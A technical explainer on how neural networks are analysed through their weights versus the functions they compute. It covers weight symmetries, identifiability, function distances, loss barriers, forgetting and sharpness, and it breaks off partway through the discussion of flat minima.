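# Function-space and parameter-space analysis of neural network generalisation

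## Weights, functions and the puzzle of generalisation

An artificial neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog". The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Parameter-space analysis describes a trained network by the values of its weights, while function-space analysis describes it by the rule from inputs to outputs that those weights compute. Many different weight settings compute the same rule, so an explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its weights may describe only one particular way of encoding the rule.

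Most networks stack units in layers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias, which also counts as a weight), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training starts from random weights and a collection of examples with known answers. The training loss measures how badly the network's outputs match those answers. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a random batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

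Nobody trains an image classifier in order to label the training images, whose labels they already have. What matters is how it does on new ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definitions. The training error of a classifier h is the fraction of its training sample that it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example (X, Y) wrong, where the fresh example comes from the same distribution D as the sample:

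L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

The distance between the two is the generalisation gap. True risk is out of reach in practice, because the distribution is unknown, so researchers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and use the error on those as an estimate. A network generalises well, in this vocabulary, when the gap is small. (Random guessing has a small gap as well, so a small gap is worth having only together with a low training error.)

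### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported the experiment that made generalisation look puzzling. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones, which destroyed any relation between image and label. They then trained four standard networks on the random labels without changing the architecture, its size or the settings of SGD. With the usual regularisers (techniques meant to prevent overfitting) switched off, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

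| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

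Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks still fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning.

In the classical account of generalisation, a learner chooses from a limited class of functions. If the class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be due to chance. Statistical learning theory formalises this idea as bounds on the gap between training and test error, but those bounds are useless for a class that can fit anything. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, measures how well a class can match random ±1 labels, and Zhang and colleagues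 expected it to be near its maximum of 1 for the networks they studied. Regularisers do not explain the networks' generalisation either. Random cropping of the images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its generalisation did not depend on them.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorems have the form "if the class is simple, then good generalisation is guaranteed", and here the class is not simple. The guarantee also covers the worst case over every possible source of data, and a network may generalise well without it on the sources found in practice.

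Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can produce any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 3,072 numbers per image, it needs 123,072 weights, about a tenth of the smallest network in the table. Such a network could give every training image its true label and every test image a wrong one. Weight settings that fit every training example (interpolating solutions) therefore include some that generalise very badly, yet ordinary training on real data does not arrive at them. Training must favour some of the fitting functions over others. This tendency is called inductive bias, and the dispute is over whether to look for it among weights or among functions.

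### One function, many weight settings

Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. Each setting is one point in this space, which has 1,649,402 dimensions for the Inception network above. Function space is the set of input-output functions that the architecture can compute. The parameter-function map assigns to each weight setting θ its function f_θ. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, 2018), though mathematicians tend to call it the "realisation map". The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it.

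The smallest network that shows the difference has two weights and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = uvx

In a toy model also used in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), one unit multiplies the input by v and the next multiplies the result by u. The settings (u, v) = (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1) all compute f(x) = x. The fibre of this function, meaning the set of all settings that compute it, is the hyperbola uv = 1. Every other nonzero slope has its own hyperbola. Parameter space is a plane, and function space is a line with one point for each slope.

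When a linear function's slope is the product of two weights, the distance between two weight settings is a poor guide to how much their functions differ. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart but give the same function, while (10, 0.2) is only 0.1 from (10, 0.1) but gives twice the slope. Although (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, their sums of squared weights are 2 and 100.01. They also differ in how fast the training loss rises around them and how far a further training step would shift the slope.

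ReLU networks have fibres of the same kind in many more dimensions. Two redundancies are present at every weight setting:

- **Permutation.** The units in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) have no natural order. Swap two of them, carry their incoming and outgoing weights along, and the function stays as it was. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases into a layer, W₂ the weights out of it and P a permutation matrix, the change is W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, which is more than 10^1166.
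- **Rescaling.** For any α > 0, relu(αz) = α·relu(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α, divide its outgoing weights by α, and leave the function alone. Each hidden unit has its own α, so each adds one continuous direction to the fibre. This is the uvx hyperbola again, once per unit, with a single branch because α has to be positive.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of other architectures. In a network with tanh units, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit, including its bias, leaves the function unchanged, whereas rescaling them generally does not. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each attention head multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, and inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them doesn't change the product.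 For a head whose queries and keys have 64 entries, this gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 directions in which the weights can move without changing the function.

### How far the function fixes the weights

If permutation and rescaling were the only redundancies, a function would determine its weights up to those changes, and the two descriptions would be nearly equivalent. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a partial result of this kind in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*. Their theorem covers architectures that never widen from the input to the last hidden layer, have at least two units in every hidden layer, and have a single output. For each such architecture, there is a weight setting such that any other network of the same shape that computes the same function on a bounded open region of inputs differs from it only by permutations and rescalings. The comparison excludes some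 degenerate networks, but almost all weight settings are non-degenerate in the required sense.

The proof uses the creases in a ReLU network's function, which consists of flat pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit switches across a hyperplane in input space, while a second-layer unit switches across a surface that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease. The pattern of which creases bend at which others determines the layer each belongs to, and a crease's position determines its unit's incoming weights, up to scale. Phuong and Lampert constructed a network with enough crossings for this method to work in every layer.

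The theorem gives one well-behaved network per architecture, whose neighbours may be well behaved too, but it does not establish whether trained networks are well behaved. Later work extended the existence result. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, argued for it where every layer is at least as wide as the input, and Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved it for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width two or more.

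It is less clear how common such settings are. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures and estimated the number of independent ways in which small changes of the weights can change the function. This number is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, since each unit can be rescaled without changing the function. At depth 4, with widths of 5, 10 and 15, 25%, 48% and 66% of networks reached this maximum. At depth 6, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. The method can only underestimate, so the true shares may be higher. When the input was kept at five dimensions, the share fell slightly as width increased. The fall with depth is steep, but these are tiny untrained networks, and it would be rash to extrapolate from them to a network with a million weights.

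The simplest source of the extra redundancy is an inactive unit. If a unit's sum is negative for every input that the earlier layers can deliver, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Two units in consecutive layers may also never be active together, in which case small changes to the weight between them have no effect. Redundancy can also be deliberate. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing ones, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

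A less obvious source is the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair of networks with two inputs and three hidden units:

relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + relu(−x₁ − 1) + relu(−x₂ − 1) − 6

relu(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + relu(x₁ + 1) + relu(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks compute the same function (both give −6 at the origin), but every incoming weight has changed sign, which positive rescaling cannot do. The pair is a counterexample to a lemma in the proof by Grigsby and colleagues, though Grillo and Montúfar's theorem now covers nearly all of the same architectures. In networks with one hidden layer, such coincidences require exactly balanced weights, and Ramakrishnan shows that there are parameter settings without them arbitrarily close to any point in parameter space.

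In deeper networks, the function determines the weights less fully. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that one can often recover the weights from the function in practice, but also that a set of networks with positive volume has further equivalences. Pruning inactive units would not remove all of these, since Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of networks in which no unit is dispensable but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks that have extra redundancy even though no pair of consecutive layers does. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) gave a complete but rather abstract answer in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*. They proved that two non-degenerate ReLU networks, even with different architectures,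 agree on the unit cube exactly when finitely many applications of the axioms of a many-valued logic turn one into the other.

Fibres also vary in size from function to function. In the uvx example, the fibre of the zero function is the pair of axes, which cross at the origin, where no small step changes the function to first order. In larger networks, when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function, so the fibre gains at least that many dimensions. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) studied networks with polynomial nonlinearities, where almost every function has only finitely many weight settings. They showed that subnetworks with switched-off units are often singular points, where function space has an edge, a cusp or a self-crossing. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of such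 models, instead calls a weight setting singular if some direction of change in the weights leaves the function unchanged to first order. By that definition, every weight setting in the uvx example is singular, although its function space is a smooth line.

### Testing an explanation against the fibre

We can test whether a quantity, such as the size of the weights, explains why a trained network generalises by moving the weights along the fibre and computing the quantity again. For instance, we can multiply one unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The output on every input stays the same, and so does the test error. If the quantity changes, it cannot by itself explain those outputs. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) also distinguishes quantities that depend only on the function from those that do not, and places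 the norm of the weights and the curvature of the loss in the second group.

Passing the check proves little about a measure. A measure may be unchanged by rescaling and still change under one of the other redundancies. This is one reason why *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance under rescaling as desirable but does not require it of the measures it compares. A measure may also be constant on every fibre and have nothing to do with generalisation, such as the network's output on one fixed photograph.

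Moving from weights to functions removes one arbitrary choice of description but may introduce another. Explanations in function space usually credit networks with a preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem linking such simplicity to good generalisation. A parametrisation is one such language and has no special claim over the others. The family sin(αx), for example, has one parameter but infinite capacity in the classical sense.

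The case for studying weights is that training acts on them. SGD computes its steps from the weights, and the steps differ along a fibre. The check above concerns a finished network with fixed weights. To explain why training arrived at this function rather than another, we have to consider the path it took through parameter space, and a good explanation may well involve quantities that vary along fibres. SGD may also reach only a small part of each fibre. A quantity that could vary enormously in principle might then vary little among trained networks and predict their test error quite well. But an explanation based on such a quantity would also have to cover where on the fibre training ends up, and why.

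Weights are also the only complete finite description of the function that we have. There are about 10^7398 possible 32 × 32 colour images with 256 levels per channel, so a table of the function would be far too large to store, but 1.6 million weights determine its output for every image. Grigsby and colleagues call parameter space a convenient but "imperfect proxy" for the functions, which seems about right.

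### All inputs or a test set

Researchers who study the function directly can only sample its values, and two functions that agree on the sample can differ greatly elsewhere. For example, x and x + 100·relu(x − 5) are equal at every input up to 5 but differ by 500 at x = 10. A test set with no inputs above 5 cannot distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish transformations of the weights that preserve the output on all inputs from those that preserve it only on a given batch of data. The sets of weights that are equivalent on a finite dataset can be much larger than the fibres. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) divides parameter space into such sets, where a continuous path can join any two settings in a set without changing any output on the dataset. For example, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that an image classifier may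 effectively ignore some input pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the loss. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies the reverse problem of when a finite set of samples is enough to recover the weights.

All networks that interpolate the CIFAR-10 training set give the same labels to the training images, so they are the same function on those images. The Inception network with 85.75% test accuracy and an interpolating network that mislabels every test image differ only in how they label other inputs, and how different they look depends on which of those inputs one examines.

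## Measuring how far apart two networks are as functions

To compare two networks f and g as functions, researchers choose a distribution of inputs and a measure of how much two outputs differ, then average that measure over inputs sampled from the distribution. The resulting distance means little on its own, so they also compute it between networks that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If f and g are no further apart than two such networks, there is little evidence that anything else about their training changed the function. The distance is computed from outputs alone, so reparametrising either network leaves it unchanged, and the two networks can have different architectures.

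Researchers usually compare two networks on held-out data from the training distribution, because true risk is an average over the same distribution. Random pixels would be a poor choice for image classifiers, since almost all such images look like static. Predicting how two networks will differ in use requires inputs like those they will receive in use, which may not resemble the training data.

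### Choosing a distance

For numerical outputs, the natural measure is the mean squared difference over the input distribution μ. Its square root is the L² distance:

d(f, g) = √( E_{x∼μ} ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² )

The L² distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so we can treat distances along a training run much like ordinary lengths. It suits classifiers less well, because doubling every logit (the raw score a classifier computes for each class) changes no predicted label but can move the network a long way.

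Classifiers and language models convert logits into probabilities, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares:

KL(f‖g) = E_{x∼μ} Σ_y p_f(y|x) log( p_f(y|x) / p_g(y|x) )

With logarithms to base 2, the KL divergence KL(f ‖ g) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outputs drawn from f with a code designed for g. It is sensitive to changes in confidence that leave the predicted label the same. But it is not symmetric, and a few outputs to which g assigns almost no probability can dominate it.

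Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, prefer KL to the correlation between two models' predictions because correlation can misrepresent how similar the models are as functions. Two untrained models both give nearly uniform probabilities, so they are almost the same function, but their correlation is near zero because their small deviations from uniform are noise. Two models that rank words identically by frequency have a correlation near one, even if one is much more confident than the other.

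The easiest measure to interpret is the share of inputs on which the two networks predict different labels. It ignores confidence. With two classes, networks that give the same class probabilities of 51% and 99% count as agreeing, but networks that give it 51% and 49% count as disagreeing. Comparing accuracy can't replace this measure, because two classifiers that are both 84% accurate may disagree on anywhere from none to 32% of the inputs.

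Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the L² distance between the networks they studied. If two networks disagree on 7% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 inputs estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

### The distance between training runs

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) give a sense of what counts as a large distance in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They recorded the log-probability that each of many language models assigns to each of 10,000 texts, and approximated the KL divergence between two models from the differences in their log-probabilities. Several of the comparisons use Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. For reference, the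 texts carry about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

| Comparison | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Pythia with 410 million weights, different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 |
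| Two models of the same type (median) | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type (median) | 2.2 |

The figure for rounding is about four times as large as the figure for a new seed, even though rounding moves each weight only slightly and a new seed changes nearly all of them completely. The two figures come from different sets of models, so the ratio is only suggestive.

The distance between networks trained from different seeds also changes during training. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The runs converged between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and slowly converged again after that. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they started, although their loss fell throughout. A baseline for judging the distance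 between two networks should therefore come from runs of the same size at the same stage of training.

Unusual runs can distort the baseline. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds but identified outliers whose loss had spiked during training. Kishino and colleagues dropped seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model for this reason, while Fehlauer and colleagues kept seed 3 among their five seeds. With so few runs, including or excluding one can noticeably shift the average.

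### Networks that differ only in their weights

The network relu(x) − relu(−x) computes x. Its two hidden units have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, so we can write its weights as (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the units gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which computes −relu(−x) + relu(x) and so still equals x. Each weight changes by 2, so the Euclidean distance between the two weight vectors is √(4 × 2²) = 4, while the distance between the functions is 0 for any inputs and any distance measure.

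Averaging the original and swapped weights gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which computes the zero function. At a fraction λ of the way along the straight line from the original weights to the swapped ones, every weight is 1 − 2λ times its original value, so the network computes (1 − 2λ)²x. If the correct answer is x, the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and the loss is the mean squared error, the loss is 0 at both ends of the line and 1/3 at the midpoint.

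The loss barrier measures this rise. For weight settings θ_A and θ_B with similar losses, it is

max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

In the example, the barrier is 1/3. Permutation alignment reorders one network's hidden units to match the other's before the barrier is measured. Here it swaps the units back, which reduces the barrier to zero.

Larger networks have too many possible orderings of their units to try them all. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced weight matching, which reorders one layer at a time to bring its weights as close as possible to the other network's, while holding the order of the other layers fixed. It cycles through the layers until nothing changes. With permutation alignment they produced the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10.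 This supported an earlier conjecture that the right permutation would bring almost any two sufficiently wide trained networks into one low-loss region, though the same paper gave a counterexample to the idea of a single region. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) recount in *BUMP* that the early success needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual and a particular kind of normalisation, a restriction that later work removed.

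Transformers need more than permutations because their layers all read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream, which one can rotate without changing the function by adjusting the neighbouring weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used gradient descent to search for such rotations that lower the loss on the line between the networks. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, also searched the redundancies inside attention heads and transformed both networks rather than one.

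| Networks and test data | Barrier, no alignment | Barrier, weight matching | Barrier, best learned alignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 models, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 410 million weights, WikiText | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 | Li and Shen |
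| Pythia, 1 billion weights, WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |

For the larger models, weight matching barely changed the barrier or raised it slightly, even though Li and Shen allowed rotations as well as permutations. So a high barrier after alignment may mean only that the search failed. It might also reflect something about the networks, because OLMo-7B, another open language model, kept a much higher barrier than Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

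A low barrier doesn't show that two networks compute the same function either. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without aligning them. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, accuracy at the midpoint was 2.7 percentage points below that of the originals, compared with 5.1 points when the networks were aligned by weight matching. In networks this wide, averaging the weights gives roughly the sum of the two networks' outputs, shrunk by a constant factor. The averaged network therefore predicts much the same labels as an ensemble of the originals, and rescaling its outputs to undo the shrinkage nearly removes the loss barrier. Such an ensemble can be accurate even when the two networks make quite different mistakes.

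Kiss and colleagues found a small effect consistent with this. Moving a wide ResNet-20 a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving it in a random direction did not help. Apparently the partner's function still differed in a useful way. Barriers are most useful for deciding whether two networks can be merged by averaging their weights. Comparing outputs is a better way to measure how much their functions differ.

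### Function distance during training

Benjamin and colleagues measured how far a network moved in function space and in parameter space between points in a training run. The ratio of function distance to weight distance fell during training and levelled off at about the same time as the test error. The same distance in weights therefore corresponds to a larger change in function early in training than late.

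Kishino and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance the weights travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while the KL divergence grew much more slowly. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, the fitted exponents were 0.91 and 0.21, so a tenfold longer interval multiplied the squared weight distance by about 8 but the KL divergence by only 1.6. Kishino and colleagues suggest that this happens because permutation symmetry maps distant weight settings to similar functions. But permuted copies of a network usually lie far apart, and training moves in small steps. Continuous redundancies, or directions that hardly affect these particular texts, seem more likely causes.

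### Limiting function change between tasks

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses the first ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy penalises changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for instance, estimates how important each weight was for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. Benjamin and colleagues instead stored some old examples x₁, …, x_n together with the old network's outputs on them, and penalised changes to those outputs:

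L_new(θ) + (λ/n) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)‖²

They tested this on permuted MNIST, a sequence of handwritten-digit classification tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Limiting function change worked better than EWC and better than retraining on the stored examples. It did not beat synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty that needs no stored examples and estimates each weight's importance from its contribution to lowering the loss during training. The experiment shows that controlling the function directly is feasible and competitive with weight penalties.

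*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) refines the function penalty. It finds that forgetting is concentrated in a few patterns of change across the outputs on old examples, so its method penalises only those patterns and leaves the network otherwise free to change.

For language models, researchers usually measure function change by KL divergence from the model before fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. According to the paper, reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it tends to find solutions closer to the original model. The paper does not identify a mechanism by which change on the new task's inputs would damage old abilities, and its experiments cover only toy models and moderately sized language models.

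The choice of inputs probably matters a lot. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on performance loss on an old task in terms of the KL divergence on that task's inputs. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses only the current task's inputs, so it protects old abilities only when the old and current tasks are similar. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, in an idealised model, that training with reverse KL (the divergence from the new model to its target) preserves old behaviour when the target explicitly includes it.

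*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) gives evidence against relying on the penalty alone. It fine-tuned the open language model Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions with three strengths of reverse-KL penalty. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could hold back learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities. Restricting the directions in which the weights could move retained those abilities more consistently. The penalty appears to have covered only responses from the fine-tuning data. If so, the bound gives no reason to expect the penalty to protect unrelated skills such as writing code. Still, in this experiment a constraint on the weights worked better than the function penalty that practitioners actually use.

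### Nearly equal functions without nearby weights

A small enough change to a network's weights changes its function only slightly on any bounded set of inputs. The converse fails, and not only because different weights can give the same function. Even if another network's function g is very close to that of a network with weights θ, the nearest weights that give g may be far from θ. In *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) call the parametrisation inverse stable when at least one weight setting for g lies near θ, with a bound on the distance.

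Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks of fixed size*, constructed a counterexample from a narrow spike. In one dimension, three hidden units suffice:

s_n(x) = (1/n) · [relu(n²x + 1) − 2·relu(n²x) + relu(n²x − 1)]

The spike is 1/n high and 2/n² wide, and its sides have slopes n and −n. For n = 100 it never rises above 0.01, so it is nearly the zero function, which a network with all its weights at zero computes exactly. But a network of fixed size needs large weights to produce a steep slope. As n grows, s_n approaches the zero function while every weight setting that computes it moves further from zero. (A random sample of inputs would almost certainly miss the spike.)

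Comparing slopes as well as values excludes the spike, but Berner and colleagues found other failures. For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden unit computes zero if its incoming weights are (1, 0) and its outgoing weight is 0. The function relu(x₂)/k is within 1/k of zero on the square [−1, 1]², and so are its slopes. For the network to compute this function, the hidden unit's output must depend only on the second input, so the first incoming weight has to move from 1 to 0, however large k is.

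Such gaps can trap training. In another example from the same paper, a hidden unit has outgoing weight 0 and incoming weights that keep it inactive on the one data point where a nonzero output would help. No small change to the weights lowers the loss, so these weights are a local minimum in parameter space. Yet some functions arbitrarily close to the current one have a lower loss, so the current function is not a local minimum in function space.

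Berner and colleagues also proved that similar functions can have similar weights in some networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In these networks, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same maximum size, and no two units have incoming weights that point in the same or opposite directions. If two such networks' slopes differ by at most δ, then some weight setting for the second has every weight within 4√δ of the corresponding weight in the first. For δ = 0.0001, that limit is 0.04. They did not settle whether a similar result holds for deep networks. For ordinary trained networks, then, a small function distance does not imply that a short stretch of training could turn one into the other.

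### Agreement on the test set and disagreement elsewhere

The main weakness of function distances is that they depend on the inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average, so by the usual procedure they are very similar functions.

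McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on examples that swap subject and object in this way ranged from 0% to 66%, so the worst and best runs disagreed on about 66% of them. On MNLI, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 6.9% of examples. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes later work in which loss barriers separated the runs that used the shortcut from those that did not.

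D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this problem is general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the predictors are different functions that the test data cannot distinguish, whereas different weight settings for the same function would be harmless.

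In an underspecified problem, networks whose training differs only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed, fail in different ways. Misleading training data is a more familiar problem. For example, D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Because those marks predicted the labels, one would expect every well-trained network to use them and to fail in the same way without them. To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues varied the arbitrary details and ran stress tests, which check behaviour on particular groups, on data from a changed source, or on deliberately modified inputs. The stress-test results varied in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, even though performance on ordinary test data did not.

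A seed that does best on one stress test may not do best on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared how far image classifiers trained from different seeds provably resist small changes to their inputs. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between the seeds' results on the two test sets was as low as 31.1%.

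Language models trained from scratch show similar unevenness. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia runs with different seeds ended up agreeing closely on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the runs finished further apart than they had been before training. Frequent words make up most of ordinary text, so the average KL divergence between two models over such text can be small even when they have learned quite different things about rare words.

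## Checking whether a sharpness measure describes the function

Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed that flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly, generalise better than sharp ones. But sharpness depends on the weights, so it can differ between two networks that give the same output on every input.

### The case for flat minima

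Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original argument, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), is based on how many bits it takes to write down a network's weights. Each weight needs many digits near a sharp minimum, where a small error raises the loss a lot, but only a few near a flat one. According to the minimum description length principle, an explanation that takes fewer bits should predict new data better, which favours the flat minimum.

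Hochreiter and Schmidhuber calculated how many bits are needed to describe a weight setting by drawing a box around it. If each weight wᵢ can move by Δwᵢ in either direction within the box, the number of bits is −Σ log₂ Δwᵢ plus a constant, so a larger box means a shorter description. Their 1994 version required the training error to stay acceptably low throughout the box. *Flat Minima* (1997) instead required the network's outputs to stay nearly the same. They tested the 1997 method on a noisy two-class task with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error is 9.27%. Ten networks with ordinary training exceeded that minimum by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, and ten trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25.

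In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues used flatness to explain why training on large batches tends to give worse test results. They trained six networks, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar, but the large-batch networks scored 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower on test data. Keskar and colleagues then searched a small box around each solution for the highest training loss. By this measure, the large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

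Their explanation was that small batches give noisy steps, which push the weights out of narrow basins but not out of wide ones. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of sharpness, because the small-batch weights also ended further from their starting point, as *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes in its summary of the experiment.

### Rescaling can make any minimum sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network at will without changing its function. The network f(x) = uvx shows how. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and half the squared error as the loss,

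L(u, v) = (uv − 1)²/2

The minima form the fibre uv = 1. At each of them, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss, which is 0 along the fibre and u² + v² across it. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001), although the function is the same at all three points.

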